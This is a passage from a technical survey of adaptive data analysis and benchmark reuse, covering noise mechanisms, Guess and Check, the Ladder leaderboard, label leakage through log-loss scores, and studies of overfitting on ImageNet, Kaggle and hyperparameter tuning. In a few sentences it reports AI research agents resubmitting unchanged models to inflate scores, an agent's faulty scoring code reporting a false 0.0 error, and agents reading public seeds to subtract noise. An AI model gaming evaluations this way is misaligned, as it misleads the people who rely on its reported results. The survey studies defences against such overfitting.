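The guarantee did not cover either run because the threshold and tolerance were set lower than the proof requires. The experimenters also used Gaussian noise instead of Laplace noise, and Dwork, Feldman and colleagues acknowledge in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* that their theorem does not extend to Gaussian noise. The results are evidence that the method works against this analyst, who was not trying to defeat it.

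### How wide the provable intervals are

Without a guarantee that applies at realistic sizes, the analyst has an answer but no margin of error. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, combined several proof techniques to get the narrowest intervals they could. For Gaussian noise of variance 1/(2n²ρ) on every score, all k answers are within the following distance of their population values, except with probability β:

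$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n\beta}\,\min_{0\le\lambda<1}\frac{2\rho k n-\ln(1-\lambda)}{\lambda}}\;+\;\frac{1}{2n}\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho}\ln\frac{4k}{\beta}}$$

The left-hand term limits overfitting, and the right-hand term limits the noise itself. A larger ρ means less noise and more overfitting, so the organiser picks the value that makes the sum smallest. (The minimum over λ only tightens the bound.) For 10,000 items and 95% confidence, the best choices give these margins:

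| Queries k | Noise on every score | New block for each query | Exact scores, queries fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±10.8 points | ±5.5 points | ±1.7 points |
| 100 | ±18.2 points | ±20.4 points | ±2.0 points |
| 1,000 | ±32.2 points | ±72.8 points | ±2.3 points |

Adding noise starts to give a smaller margin than splitting at about 70 queries, when both margins are already 17 points. The formula also gives wide margins at high confidence levels. At 99.5% confidence, the margin for 10,000 items is at least ten points, even for a single query.

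Better proofs could improve this only to a limited extent. Rogers and colleagues attacked the Gaussian mechanism with 5,000 items and up to 50,000 queries, and caused typical errors within a factor of 2.5 of the corresponding bound. Their best attack on Thresholdout caused errors much further below the bound, and the gap grew with k. At 95% confidence, Thresholdout's provable margin of error is at least √20 times the threshold, so a four-point threshold gives a margin of at least 18 points, however large the test set.

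### Guess and Check

Because these intervals must hold against the worst possible analyst, Rogers and colleagues proposed checking how much the actual analyst overfits. Their method, Guess and Check, randomly splits the held-out items into a guess set and a check set.

1. Any mechanism, such as Gaussian noise or Thresholdout, uses the guess set to propose an answer and a margin.
2. Guess and Check computes the exact average on the check set, which has its own margin of error.
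3. If the check set's whole interval fits inside the proposed one, the analyst receives the proposal. The population value is very probably in the smaller interval, so it is in the larger one too.
4. If it doesn't fit, the check has failed. The analyst receives the check-set average, rounded, with the proposed margin.

A failure makes later checks stricter, because the rounded average reveals information about the check set. The method counts every sequence of passes, failures and rounded answers that could have occurred so far, and applies a union bound over them. As long as every check passes, there is only one such sequence. With 5,000 check items and 95% confidence overall, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 4.7 points at the 5,000th query if no check has failed, and 8.6 points after four failures with answers rounded to the nearest point.

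Rogers and colleagues tested this method on a simulated analyst with up to 40,000 queries. It gave valid margins for roughly a hundred times as many queries as the best Gaussian bound allowed, and with about 2,000 items or more it beat simple baselines such as data splitting. When Thresholdout made the guesses and there were at least 8,000 items, the number of queries with valid margins rose by almost another factor of a hundred. In a run with 30,000 items, only four of 40,000 checks failed, and the stated margin was almost always less than twice the actual error.

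However, that analyst asked its hard adaptive queries only at perfect squares (the 4th query, the 9th, the 16th and so on), or about 200 times in 40,000 queries. An agent that reacts to every score could fail many more checks, which would widen its margins.

### Mechanisms without noise

The check in Guess and Check adds no noise. Its validity comes from counting the possible records of answers the analyst could have seen, an idea Dwork and colleagues had already used in SparseValidate, a companion to Thresholdout. The analyst asks yes-or-no questions about the test set, such as whether a model's test score is more than four points below its training score, and gets true answers until B of them have been yes. With k questions, there are at most about k<sup>B</sup> possible records. For n test items and a tolerance of α, a union bound covers them all if B is no more than α²n/ln k. With 10,000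 items, 5,000 questions and a five-point tolerance, the limit is two yeses.

This budget grows in proportion to n, while Thresholdout's can grow almost as fast as n². In 2026, Cohen and colleagues proved a similar limit for all deterministic, or noise-free, mechanisms. For each one, there is a population on which an analyst with unlimited computing power has at least a 90% chance of forcing an error of more than ten points within order n log n queries.

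The attack is easiest to follow when the mechanism uses only a query's values on the test items it holds. The population is uniform over N = 20n items.

1. The analyst lists all N<sup>n</sup> test sets that the mechanism might hold. For each candidate, the analyst runs the mechanism's program to see how it would answer any query.
2. The analyst considers a series of queries. The first is 0 on every item, each later one changes a single item from 0 to 1, and the last is 1 everywhere. Accurate answers must start near 0 and end near 1.
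3. A single change can affect the answer only for candidates that contain the changed item. The candidates therefore can't all move from below 0.5 to above it together, and for some query in the middle no answer fits more than 90% of them.
4. The analyst submits that query and crosses out every candidate that would have answered differently, which removes at least a tenth of them.
5. The analyst repeats this with the remaining candidates until only one is left.

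In later rounds, some items may belong to most of the remaining candidates, and changing one of these could move nearly all the answers. The analyst therefore gives these items the value 1 throughout. There can be at most 1.25n of them, about 6% of the population. Once the analyst knows the test set, the mechanism cannot distinguish a query that is 1 only on the test items from one that is 1 everywhere. The true average is at most 5% for the first query and exactly 100% for the second, so at least one answer is badly wrong.

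For n = 10,000, the proof's count comes to about 1.2 million queries, against an n² of 100 million.

Extending this to mechanisms that read the whole query was harder. Encrypting the query, as Hardt and Ullman did, fails because a deterministic mechanism could use the encrypted text as a source of randomness. Cohen and colleagues instead hide each population item among a huge number of possible locations and fill the unused locations with random bits. They choose these bits so that neighbouring queries get the same answer, above or below 0.5, from every candidate that lacks the changed item. An earlier version, from July 2026, covered only special cases, and they obtained the general proof with ChatGPT (Astra 6).

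The analyst has to be different for each mechanism. A randomized mechanism picks a deterministic one by chance, so an analyst that could defeat all deterministic mechanisms this quickly would also defeat randomized ones. But randomized mechanisms can withstand about n² queries.

### How much randomness is enough

A small amount of true randomness barely helps against an unlimited analyst. If the mechanism uses b private random bits, the analyst adds the 2<sup>b</sup> possible bit strings to the list of candidates and eliminates them in the same way. The attack takes on the order of n log n + b queries. By the proof's count, a secret 128-bit seed delays failure by about 840 queries. To answer n² queries, the mechanism needs about n² private bits, up to logarithmic factors.

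No real analyst could carry this out, because with 10,000 test items the initial list has about 10<sup>53,000</sup> entries. Cohen and colleagues showed that, against an analyst with limited computing power, a deterministic mechanism can answer about n² queries, as many as randomized ones can, assuming that secure pseudorandom generators exist. Researchers had long believed this but had not written out a proof.

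The mechanism gets its random bits from the test set itself. It takes half the items and divides most of them into about √(n/2) blocks. In each block it compares the first half with the second half in dictionary order, and records 1 if the first half comes earlier and 0 if it comes later. The items are independent draws, so swapping the two halves is equally likely, and each bit is a fair coin toss. With 10,000 test items this gives about 70 bits. A pseudorandom generator stretches them into as many as the mechanism needs, and an ordinary noise mechanism uses these to answer queries from the other half of the items. (If one item makes up at least 95% of the sample, the mechanism simply returns the query's value on that item.)

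If an efficient analyst could make this version fail, anyone could use that analyst to tell pseudorandom bits from truly random ones. They would run the game with the bits as the source of noise and check whether the answers went wrong. No efficient test can tell the two apart if the generator is secure.

The organiser therefore needs noise that the analyst can't predict. An ordinary pseudorandom generator is enough if its seed is secret. If the seed is fixed in a public evaluation script, an agent that reads the script can compute the noise and subtract it.

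### Noise that comes with the evaluation

Many benchmark scores already contain some randomness, because a language model can answer the same question differently on two runs, and a model that grades the answers can be inconsistent too. This noise can't be relied on to protect a reused test set, because nobody has matched the amount of noise to the number of queries.

The noise from variation in a model's answers is often too small to protect the test set. If the answers to 10,000 items vary independently, the score's standard deviation is at most half a percentage point. Even with that much noise, the majority-vote attack would reach 71% on the test set after 10,000 queries, compared with 79% when scores are exact. The analyst can also remove the noise by submitting models that give the same answer to an item every time.

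Even when the noise is large, an analyst can reduce it by submitting the same model repeatedly and averaging the scores. Averaging 25 submissions cuts the noise to a fifth. An organiser who adds noise deliberately has already allowed for these repetitions, since each one counts towards k.

Resubmission can also inflate a score without any overfitting to the items. If the evaluation noise is one point, the best of 100 submissions of the same model will score about 2.5 points above the model's average. Some AI research agents have resubmitted unchanged models. A guarantee for deliberate noise covers all k answers, including the highest, so the top score can't be off by more than α. An organiser could also store each score and return it whenever the same model is resubmitted, though an analyst can get around this by making a trivial change to the model.

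Some randomness in scoring helps against particular attacks. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) describes an attacker that made 8,000 queries to a 200-item audit set and saw only the scores. When the audit reused the same items and returned exact scores, the attacker produced an average gap of 3.24 on the audit's compression-based scale, about twice the allowed 1.64, and won all 20 runs. Scoring each query on a fresh subsample reduced the gap to 1.37. Rounding the scores, which involves no randomness, reduced it to zero.

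Neither kind of noise helps when the scoring is wrong. *AIRA_2* (2026) gives an example from a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. An agent wrote its own scoring code, which mistakenly compared text labels with numbers and reported an error of 0.0 for an unremarkable model. The search process then treated that model as the best candidate. *AIRA_2* addresses this by taking scoring out of the agent's control.

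## How much protection comes from giving less feedback per submission?

An organiser can also protect a test set without adding noise, by returning less information about each submission. The counting argument behind SparseValidate and Guess and Check gives a bound for any kind of feedback, including rounded scores and leaderboards that show only new records.

### Counting the possible transcripts

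A transcript is the list of all the answers an analyst receives during a run. Suppose the organiser's rules allow at most M different transcripts. The analyst can use training data, background knowledge and random numbers freely, but learns about the test set only from the answers.

1. Fix the analyst's random numbers and imagine giving the analyst each possible transcript in turn, including those that the real test set would never produce. Each transcript leads to one final model, so there are at most M possible final models.
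2. Nobody needs the test set to write down this list of models, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each of them.
3. By the union bound, the chance that any model on the list has a test score more than α from its population accuracy is at most 2Me<sup>−2nα²</sup>.

Setting this equal to β, the permitted chance of failure, and solving for α gives the margin:

$$|\text{test score} - \text{population accuracy}| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\beta)}{2n}}$$

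Dwork and colleagues introduced this argument in 2015, alongside Thresholdout. The quantity log₂ M is a description length, the number of bits needed to specify the final model to someone who knows the analyst's methods but has never seen the test set. If a transcript has b bits, the margin is roughly √(0.35b/n), so it depends on how many bits are revealed per test item.

An exact score on 10,000 items has 10,001 possible values, which is 13.3 bits. A score in whole percent has 101 possible values, or about 6.7 bits. The table gives the resulting 95% margins for the last submission in a run, and that submission can depend on all the earlier answers.

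| Feedback per submission (n = 10,000) | Bits per answer | Margin for the 100th submission | Margin for the 1,000th submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 13.3 | 21 points | 68 points |
| Score in whole percent | 6.7 | 15 points | 48 points |
| Yes or no | 1 | 6 points | 19 points |

Rounding scores to whole percent halves the number of bits in each score but reduces the margin by only about 30%. It also doesn't stop the majority-vote attack. With 10,000 items, about a third of random classifiers get a rounded score other than 50%. If the analyst flips those below 50% and takes a majority vote of this third alone, the vote scores about 80% on the test set after 10,000 queries. The original attack, which used exact scores, reached 79%. The results are similar because the classifiers that round to 50% had exact scores close to 50% and contributed little to the vote.

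If the organiser rounds scores to the nearest five points, almost every random classifier gets 50%. But suppose the analyst already knows the labels of 500 easy items and has every classifier answer them correctly. This raises the average score to 52.5%, the boundary between rounding to 50% and rounding to 55%. The analyst can now tell from the rounded score whether a classifier did better or worse than average on the other items.

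The majority vote uses only one bit per query and creates a gap of 10 points after 1,000 queries, so no proof could lower the table's 19-point margin below 10. To get below 10 points, the organiser has to restrict which bits the analyst can get.

### Labels leaked by precise scores

Some scores reveal much more about the test labels than accuracy does. Log-loss, a common measure in competitions, grades the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible labels and penalises confident mistakes heavily. Because the submitter can state a different level of confidence for each item, a log-loss score depends on which labels the submission got right, not only on how many.

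*Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) proves that a single log-loss score can reveal every label in a test set, given unlimited numerical precision. Some of the paper's attacks also work with limited precision or added noise.

Scores reported at ordinary precision had already exposed the test labels in a real competition. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, describes entering the first stage of a contest to classify cervical images into three categories. Kaggle allowed five submissions a day and reported the log-loss on all 512 test images. Whitehill recovered all 512 labels in fewer than 100 submissions and ranked fourth of 848 entrants without training a classifier. The labels contain about 810 bits of information, so each score revealed more than eight bits on average.

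The limit of five submissions a day did not prevent this, because the contest lasted for weeks. Whitehill fell to 225th place in the final ranking, which Kaggle based on a larger set of images. This supports Whitehill's recommendation that organisers rank entrants only on items that have never contributed to a reported score.

### The Ladder

Most submissions to a leaderboard don't beat the current best, and the organiser can decline to score them. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the assumption behind this the leaderboard principle: a researcher cares only whether a model improved on the previous best. Blum and Hardt turned it into a weaker goal for the mechanism. Let R(f<sub>i</sub>) be the population risk of the i-th model and R<sub>t</sub> the error rate on display after t submissions. The leaderboard error is

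$$\max_{1\le t\le k}\Big|\min_{1\le i\le t} R(f_i) - R_t\Big|$$

This compares the displayed number only with the best model so far. To keep it small, Blum and Hardt proposed the Ladder mechanism, which has a step size s and handles each submission as follows.

1. It computes the model's error rate on the test set.
2. If this is lower than the displayed rate by more than s, it displays the new rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of s.
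3. Otherwise it leaves the display unchanged.

If the step is one percentage point and the displayed error rate is 12%, a model with an error rate of 11.4% does not change the display, but a model with an error rate of 10.7% changes it to 11%.

Since every update lowers the displayed rate by at least s, there can be only about 1/s updates, however many models the analyst submits. The times and values of the updates determine the whole transcript. Blum and Hardt showed that (1/s + 2) log₂(4k/s) bits are enough to record them, so with probability at least 1 − β the leaderboard error is at most

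$$s + \sqrt{\frac{(1/s+2)\ln(4k/s)+\ln(2/\beta)}{2n}}$$

A small step allows many updates and so more overfitting, while a large step makes the displayed scores coarse. The best step size is of order (log(kn)/n)<sup>1/3</sup>, which gives a leaderboard error of the same order.

For 10,000 items, 1,000 submissions and a five-point step, the formula gives a margin of 16 points at 95% confidence. Five of those points come from the step and 11 from possible overfitting. That is a wide margin for a single leaderboard, but it barely grows with the number of submissions. A million submissions would raise it to 19 points.

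Blum and Hardt also proved that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below order √(log k/n), even if the analyst fixes all the models in advance. If the best of k models beats the rest by less than about that amount, n test items are too few to identify it reliably.

Cohen and colleagues proved that deterministic mechanisms can be made to fail after n log n queries. The Ladder adds no noise, yet it can handle far more queries than that. The two results are consistent because the proof concerns mechanisms that must answer every query accurately, whereas the Ladder returns the old best score for any model that fails to beat it, even a useless one. This weaker goal also lets the Ladder avoid the n² limit.

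### The Ladder on attacks and competition data

A fixed step size is hard to choose before a competition, so Blum and Hardt designed a version without one. It updates the displayed score when a new model's advantage over the current best exceeds one standard error of the difference between them, calculated item by item. On a 10,000-item test, the required improvement is about 0.2 points if exactly one of the two models is right on 4% of items, and 0.6 points if that share is 36%. This allows finer distinctions between similar models, but the rule is a heuristic, because the usual significance test assumes models that don't depend on the test set and the proof for the original Ladder doesn't cover this version.

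They tested the Ladder with an adapted majority vote that combined only the random classifiers that set a new record. On 4,000 labels, the final score stayed within the error expected from picking the best of k random classifiers. The analyst has few classifiers to combine because new records quickly become rare. Among 1,000 random classifiers, only about seven on average beat all their predecessors, even with no minimum improvement required.

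They then used the Ladder to recompute the rankings of a real Kaggle competition on photo quality, which had 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams. Within the top ten, two entries swapped places in the final ranking and three moved in the public one. These changes mean little because most of the top ten were so close. Only two of the nine runners-up differed significantly from the leader after a correction for multiple tests. Since this competition had little overfitting to begin with, the result shows only that the Ladder does little harm to an honest competition. The evidence that it prevents overfitting comes from the simulated attack.

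A public competition needs a score for every team, and the simplest solution is to run a separate Ladder for each account. Someone with several accounts can then combine the feedback from each Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that keeping the error below α with A accounts takes about A/α³ test items, ignoring logarithmic factors. Fifty research agents that share their results would therefore need up to fifty times the test items if each had its own Ladder. If they all submit to one Ladder, their submissions add to k, which requires few extra test items.

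### Adding noise to the Ladder

The Ladder's error shrinks as n<sup>−1/3</sup>, more slowly than the n<sup>−1/2</sup> rate for models fixed in advance. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) narrows this gap by adding Laplace noise to each comparison and each displayed score. The Shaky Ladder's error is n<sup>−2/5</sup>, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The exponent comes from a differential privacy calculation. If each update has privacy parameter η, the noise scale is about 1/(ηn), and the step s has to be about that large to prevent false updates. There are up to 1/s updates, so their total privacy parameter is about η/√s, which is also the approximate bound on overfitting. Setting this bound equal to s gives s = n<sup>−2/5</sup>.

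| Leaderboard | Order of the error | Items for an error of one point, without constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Original Ladder | n<sup>−1/3</sup> | 1,000,000 |
| Shaky Ladder | n<sup>−2/5</sup> | 100,000 |
| Models fixed in advance | n<sup>−1/2</sup> | 10,000 |

Hardt also proved that the original Ladder can't match this rate. The proof covers every leaderboard whose updates are likely to be very close to the exact test score. It adapts the majority vote for an analyst who already knows the labels of some easy items. The first classifier gets these items wrong, and each later one corrects a few more, so every submission sets a record and receives a score.

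The error rate can fall by s only about 1/s times, so the analyst collects about 1/s useful scores. A majority vote over that many classifiers gains about √(1/(sn)), which equals s when s = n<sup>−1/3</sup>. A smaller s would give the analyst more scores and a larger gain, while a larger s would itself add to the error.

In Hardt's simulations, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n, or three percentage points for 10,000 items, mostly neutralised the ordinary majority-vote attack. That is less noise than the theorem requires, but the simulations tested only this one known attack.

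In 2017 there was good reason to think that n<sup>−2/5</sup> would be hard to beat, because Hardt showed that any better leaderboard would also improve on the best known way to answer about 1/α general adaptive queries. The 2026 mechanism of Gribelyuk and colleagues has since made that improvement. It needs on the order of 1/α² items, apart from logarithmic factors, while the older noise methods needed 1/α<sup>2.5</sup>. This removes the obstacle but doesn't produce a better leaderboard, because Hardt showed only that a better leaderboard would give a better way to answer queries, not the reverse.

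### One bit per submission

The original Ladder displays a score at every update. Bertran and colleagues' variant returns only one bit, which shows whether the new model beat the best so far on the test set. The AI agents in their experiments found models about as good with this one bit as with full scores. The variant has no step size, so a gain of a single test item counts as an improvement. The organiser limits the number of improvements directly, by ending the run after a set number of submissions or a set number of improvements, whichever comes first.

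This reveals far less than one unrestricted bit per submission, because most answers are "no". To reconstruct the transcript up to the j-th improvement, it is enough to know where the improvements occurred. The first submission always counts as one, since there is nothing to beat. The other j − 1 can fall anywhere among the remaining k − 1 submissions, so the number of possible transcripts is at most

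$$\binom{k-1}{j-1}$$

For each of these patterns, the analyst would arrive at one particular model, whatever the test set contains. The description-length bound then gives the margin at the j-th improvement:

$$\alpha_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{\beta_j}\binom{k-1}{j-1}\right)}$$

where β<sub>j</sub> is the share of the permitted failure probability assigned to that improvement.

In an example with 10,000 test items, 1,000 submissions and at most seven improvements, the 5% chance of failure is divided equally among the seven. At the seventh improvement there are about 1.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> possible transcripts, which is equivalent to 50 bits. The margin is 1.7 points at the first improvement and 4.5 points at the seventh, compared with 19 points for 1,000 unrestricted bits.

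| Submissions allowed (n = 10,000) | Improvements allowed | Margin at the last improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 | 4.5 points |
| 10,000 | 7 | 5.2 points |
| 1,000,000 | 7 | 6.4 points |
| 1,000 | 20 | 7.0 points |
| 1,000 | 50 | 10.0 points |

Additional improvements therefore widen the error margin much more than additional submissions do. This is the same idea as SparseValidate, with a more careful count. With 10,000 test items, 5,000 queries and a five-point tolerance, SparseValidate's formula allowed two "yes" answers, whereas this one allows six improvements, with a margin of 4.7 points on the sixth.

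The margins are even narrower for models with high accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable case, a model that is right half the time. Bertran and colleagues replaced it with a bound that uses the observed accuracy. With this bound, if the seventh improvement in the first row scores 94%, its population accuracy is between 91.6% and 95.9%.

### What the analyst and the organiser give up

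The guarantee covers only the models that became the running best. If an analyst wants to know whether a cheaper monitor is nearly as good as the current one, the bit shows only that it didn't win, not how much it lost by.

Small gains are a problem for both kinds of Ladder. With a five-point step, the original Ladder may show no change when an analyst reduces the error rate from 10% to 6%. The one-bit variant registers any gain, even one that may be due to luck, and each gain uses up part of the allowance. If the margin of error at the seventh improvement is 4.5 points, a test score one point above the previous best is weak evidence that the new model is better on the population.

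The organiser also has to fix the limits before the run. Choosing them afterwards, to match a transcript that happened to contain few improvements, would invalidate the union bound. However, a generous limit on improvements widens the margin only slightly. If the organiser divides the failure probability among all 1,000 possible improvements instead of seven, the margin at the seventh rises from 4.5 to 4.8 points. The run can then continue past the seventh improvement, though the margin widens with each further one.

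The organiser can publish the winner's exact score after the run ends. If the analyst resumes work on the same test set after seeing that score, the count of transcripts must include it, which adds about 13 bits for a test set of 10,000 items.

### Several criteria

Both kinds of Ladder assume that everyone agrees on what "best" means. Many evaluations report several criteria, such as accuracy, cost and different kinds of misbehaviour, and users weigh them differently, so a model can be best for some users without being best overall.

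For example, three models submitted in turn might have error rates on two criteria of 10% and 90%, 40% and 40%, and 90% and 10%. With equal weights, the second model's average error is ten points lower than the first's. For a user who cares only about the second criterion, the third model has the lowest error. Each model sets a record for some user when it arrives, so a leaderboard that serves every user has to reveal something about all three.

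With one criterion, the error rate can fall by a fixed step only a limited number of times. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) proved that if users may choose any weights, the number of possible records can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. For a fixed number of criteria and a fixed tolerance, the required number of test items still grows only with log k. But once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log k, the required number of items grows with √k, as it does for a mechanism that must answer every query.

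The √k requirement applies even to a leaderboard that hides the scores and only names an approximately best model. Restricting the choice of weights helps, because if users can compare models on only one criterion at a time, the number of possible records grows linearly with the number of criteria instead of exponentially.

Allouah and Duchi tested the effect on archived results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria. Each of their submissions was a router, a rule that sends each question to one of two existing models. They made the routing choices at random, kept the routers that the feedback favoured, and combined them by majority vote. They used up to 32,768 submissions per attack and compared two kinds of feedback:

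- A single-score leaderboard revealed a router's overall score only if it set a new record.
- A multi-criteria leaderboard revealed all of a router's scores unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every criterion and better on one.

A trial counted as a success if the final router ranked first against the real models on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. Averaged over the four benchmarks, this happened in 95% of trials with multi-criteria feedback and 49% with a single score. The final router never ranked first on the held-out questions. The 49% rate is also a reason for caution about single-score leaderboards that show every new record, however small.

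Requiring a minimum improvement made the attack less successful. On HELM Capabilities, a suite of five language-model tests, a minimum of half a percentage point reduced the share of false winners to 67% with multi-criteria feedback and 8% with a single score. Larger minimums reduced that share further but also hid real improvements, which beyond a certain point made the published scores less accurate.

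## Why has heavy benchmark reuse done less damage than the worst case allows?

Researchers have scored thousands of models on some popular test sets, enough for a damaging majority-vote attack. Two 2019 studies checked how much overfitting this reuse had caused.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller image-classification benchmark. Researchers had been tuning models on both for almost ten years. The team took images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and scored existing models on 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

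This looks like severe overfitting, but the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the best models tended to lose the least. Straight lines fit the results well:

$$\text{CIFAR-10: } \text{new} = 1.69 \times \text{old} - 72.7 \qquad \text{ImageNet: } \text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2$$

The second formula gives new-image scores of 57.5% and 68.6% for ImageNet models that scored 70% and 80% on the old images, so the better model's lead grows from 10 points to about 11. If researchers had mostly been fitting noise in the old test set, the latest models should have lost the most accuracy, because their builders had the most earlier scores to learn from.

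### Why a drop on new data need not be overfitting

The drop from the old score to the new one has three parts:

$$\underbrace{(\text{old score} - \text{old population})}_{\text{overfitting gap}} + \underbrace{(\text{old population} - \text{new population})}_{\text{change in difficulty}} + \underbrace{(\text{new population} - \text{new score})}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

With 10,000 new images, sampling error is at most about one percentage point at 95% confidence. The difficulty of the images affects accuracy far more. Recht and colleagues made three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidates, changing only how they used the annotators' votes to select images. Average accuracy on the new sets ranged from 11.8 points below accuracy on the original test set to 2.1 points above it.

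They also describe a model in which each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(skill − difficulty). If difficulty follows a normal distribution and the new images are harder on average but no more varied, Φ<sup>−1</sup>(accuracy) falls by the same amount for every classifier. One CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 93.0% to 84.9%, a shift of 0.44. The same shift would take the best classifier from 98.4% to 95.5% and an older method from 85.6% to 73.2%, and their measured accuracies were 95.5% and 73.1%. A change in difficulty therefore explains both the drop and the slope above 1, with no sign that the best classifier had overfitted more than the older one.

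*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced part of the change in difficulty to a statistical mistake. Recht's team had matched new ImageNet images to old ones by the share of annotators who accepted an image's label. With only about ten annotators per image, that share was noisy. The candidate pool contained many poor images, and some passed by luck, which is the winner's curse again, applied to images instead of models. When Engstrom and colleagues showed the images to 40 annotators each, the average share was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point accuracy drop remained unexplained.

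Some of that remainder could still be overfitting. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't rule out a penalty that is roughly the same for every model. To detect one, researchers need a second test set from the same random draw as the first.

Kaggle competitions offer a way to check whether repeated use of a test set inflates scores. The platform usually splits each test set at random, shows entrants their scores on the public part, and reveals scores on the private part only at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference was mostly within two percentage points and was as likely to be negative as positive. Five competitions had larger differences, but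 these had non-random splits or very small test sets. One public set had 90 items, and another competition's data came from only seven people.

The top tenth of submissions in each competition showed more signs of overfitting, but the effect was typically less than a point. One speech-recognition competition received 24,263 submissions for a public set of 3,171 items. With that many queries, the majority-vote attack would reach 99% on a binary test set of the same size. Yet the competition's top submissions did slightly better on the private items than on the public ones. Roelofs and colleagues did not analyse changes in rank, because chance alone can reorder entries with nearly equal scores.

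### Tuning on the test set on purpose

Both studies had to infer overfitting from models that other people had built. In October 2026, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured it directly by doing what textbooks forbid. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that builders fix before training. The experiment covered eight architectures on each of five benchmarks: CIFAR-10, a small synthetic benchmark called MNIST-1D, and three language tasks. For each of the 40 pairs, the researchers repeated this procedure 30 times:

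1. Split the data at random into a training set and equally large validation and test sets.
2. Draw 30 random hyperparameter configurations, including the random seed, and train a model with each.
3. Pick the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score.
4. Compare the two models' test scores.

The experiment used 36,000 trained models. Because the validation and test sets are interchangeable, models picked on validation data and models picked on test data are equally good on average in the population. The average difference in their test scores is therefore entirely inflation from picking on the test set. Results on 2,000 separate CIFAR images were consistent with this, with the models picked on validation data averaging 86.16% and those picked on test data averaging 86.12%.

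The table compares the inflation with Russo and Zou's bound for the best of 30 models, σ√(2 ln 30), calculated at each benchmark's typical accuracy.

| Benchmark | Test items per run | Average inflation, lowest to highest architecture | Bound for best of 30 | Runs with no inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | about 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 points | 0.6 points | 48% |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | about 1,763 | 0.20 to 0.85 points | 2.3 points | 20% |
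| MRPC (paraphrase detection) | about 750 | 0.99 to 1.58 points | 3.5 points | 13% |
| MNIST-1D | about 736 | 0.72 to 1.56 points | 4.7 points | 41% |
| RTE (textual entailment) | about 509 | 1.26 to 2.81 points | 5.4 points | 26% |

In most runs without inflation, the same model won on both sets, so tuning on the test set gained nothing.

The inflation was statistically significant for all 40 pairs, but significance was easy to reach because the model with the best test score can't score lower on the test set than the other pick. A positive difference in just four of the 30 runs would have been enough. The size of the inflation is more informative. For 35 of the 40 pairs, the average inflation was smaller than the run-to-run standard deviation of the honestly tuned model's score. The top model was the same on every benchmark, and the full rankings were identical on three of them. On each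 of the other two, a single pair of neighbours swapped places.

Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set is relatively harmless if everyone does it and reports it. The condition matters because averaging over many runs reduces run-to-run noise but doesn't remove the score inflation from test-set tuning. On MRPC, the language model DeBERTa beat RoBERTa 86.2% to 86.0% when both were tuned on validation data. If RoBERTa alone had been tuned on the test set, it would have won with 87.1%.

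The experiment also tested only the mildest kind of reuse. Random search ignores earlier scores when it chooses the next configuration, so the union bound covers it. The largest search tried 100 configurations of a single network on MNIST-1D, with 10,000 test items. Even then, 16 of its 30 runs had no inflation. The experiment doesn't measure how much inflation accumulates when many research groups build on one another's scores for years.

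### Searches that lose ground or use earlier scores

Even modest noise can make a search choose a worse model than one it has already found. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer call this overtuning in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025). At any point in a search, the current choice is the configuration with the best validation score so far. Overtuning is the amount by which its true error exceeds the lowest true error of any choice up to that point. If an earlier choice had an error of 10% and the current one has 11%, overtuning is one point. Relative overtuning divides this amount by the largest improvement the search had achieved over its first configuration. A value of 1 means the search has lost all its progress.

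Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of tuning runs. Excluding the 38.5% of runs in which tuning never helped much, about 60% had no overtuning, but about 10% had relative overtuning above 1, meaning the final configuration was worse than the starting one. Results varied widely between collections. In the collection they analysed most closely, with datasets of 500 to 5,000 items, more data and repeated cross-validation made overtuning rarer and milder.

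Most of those runs used random search or a fixed grid. Bayesian optimization, a common alternative, chooses each new configuration using a statistical model fitted to all earlier scores, so its queries are adaptive. Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, compared it with random search on 64 datasets, with 250 configurations per search and 100 repetitions. If an optimizer adapts to noise, the configurations it proposes late in a search should overfit more than the early ones. With Bayesian optimization, later configurations overfit more on 41 of 48 classification datasets but only 3 of 16 regression datasets.

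The overfitting was small. On a census dataset with 500 validation items, late proposals overfitted by about 0.8 points on average, and the configuration finally chosen by about 2.2 points. By comparison, a majority-vote attack with 250 queries on 500 binary items would gain 21 points. Bayesian optimization still found better configurations than random search. In Schneider and colleagues' analysis, it made overtuning slightly more likely but less severe.

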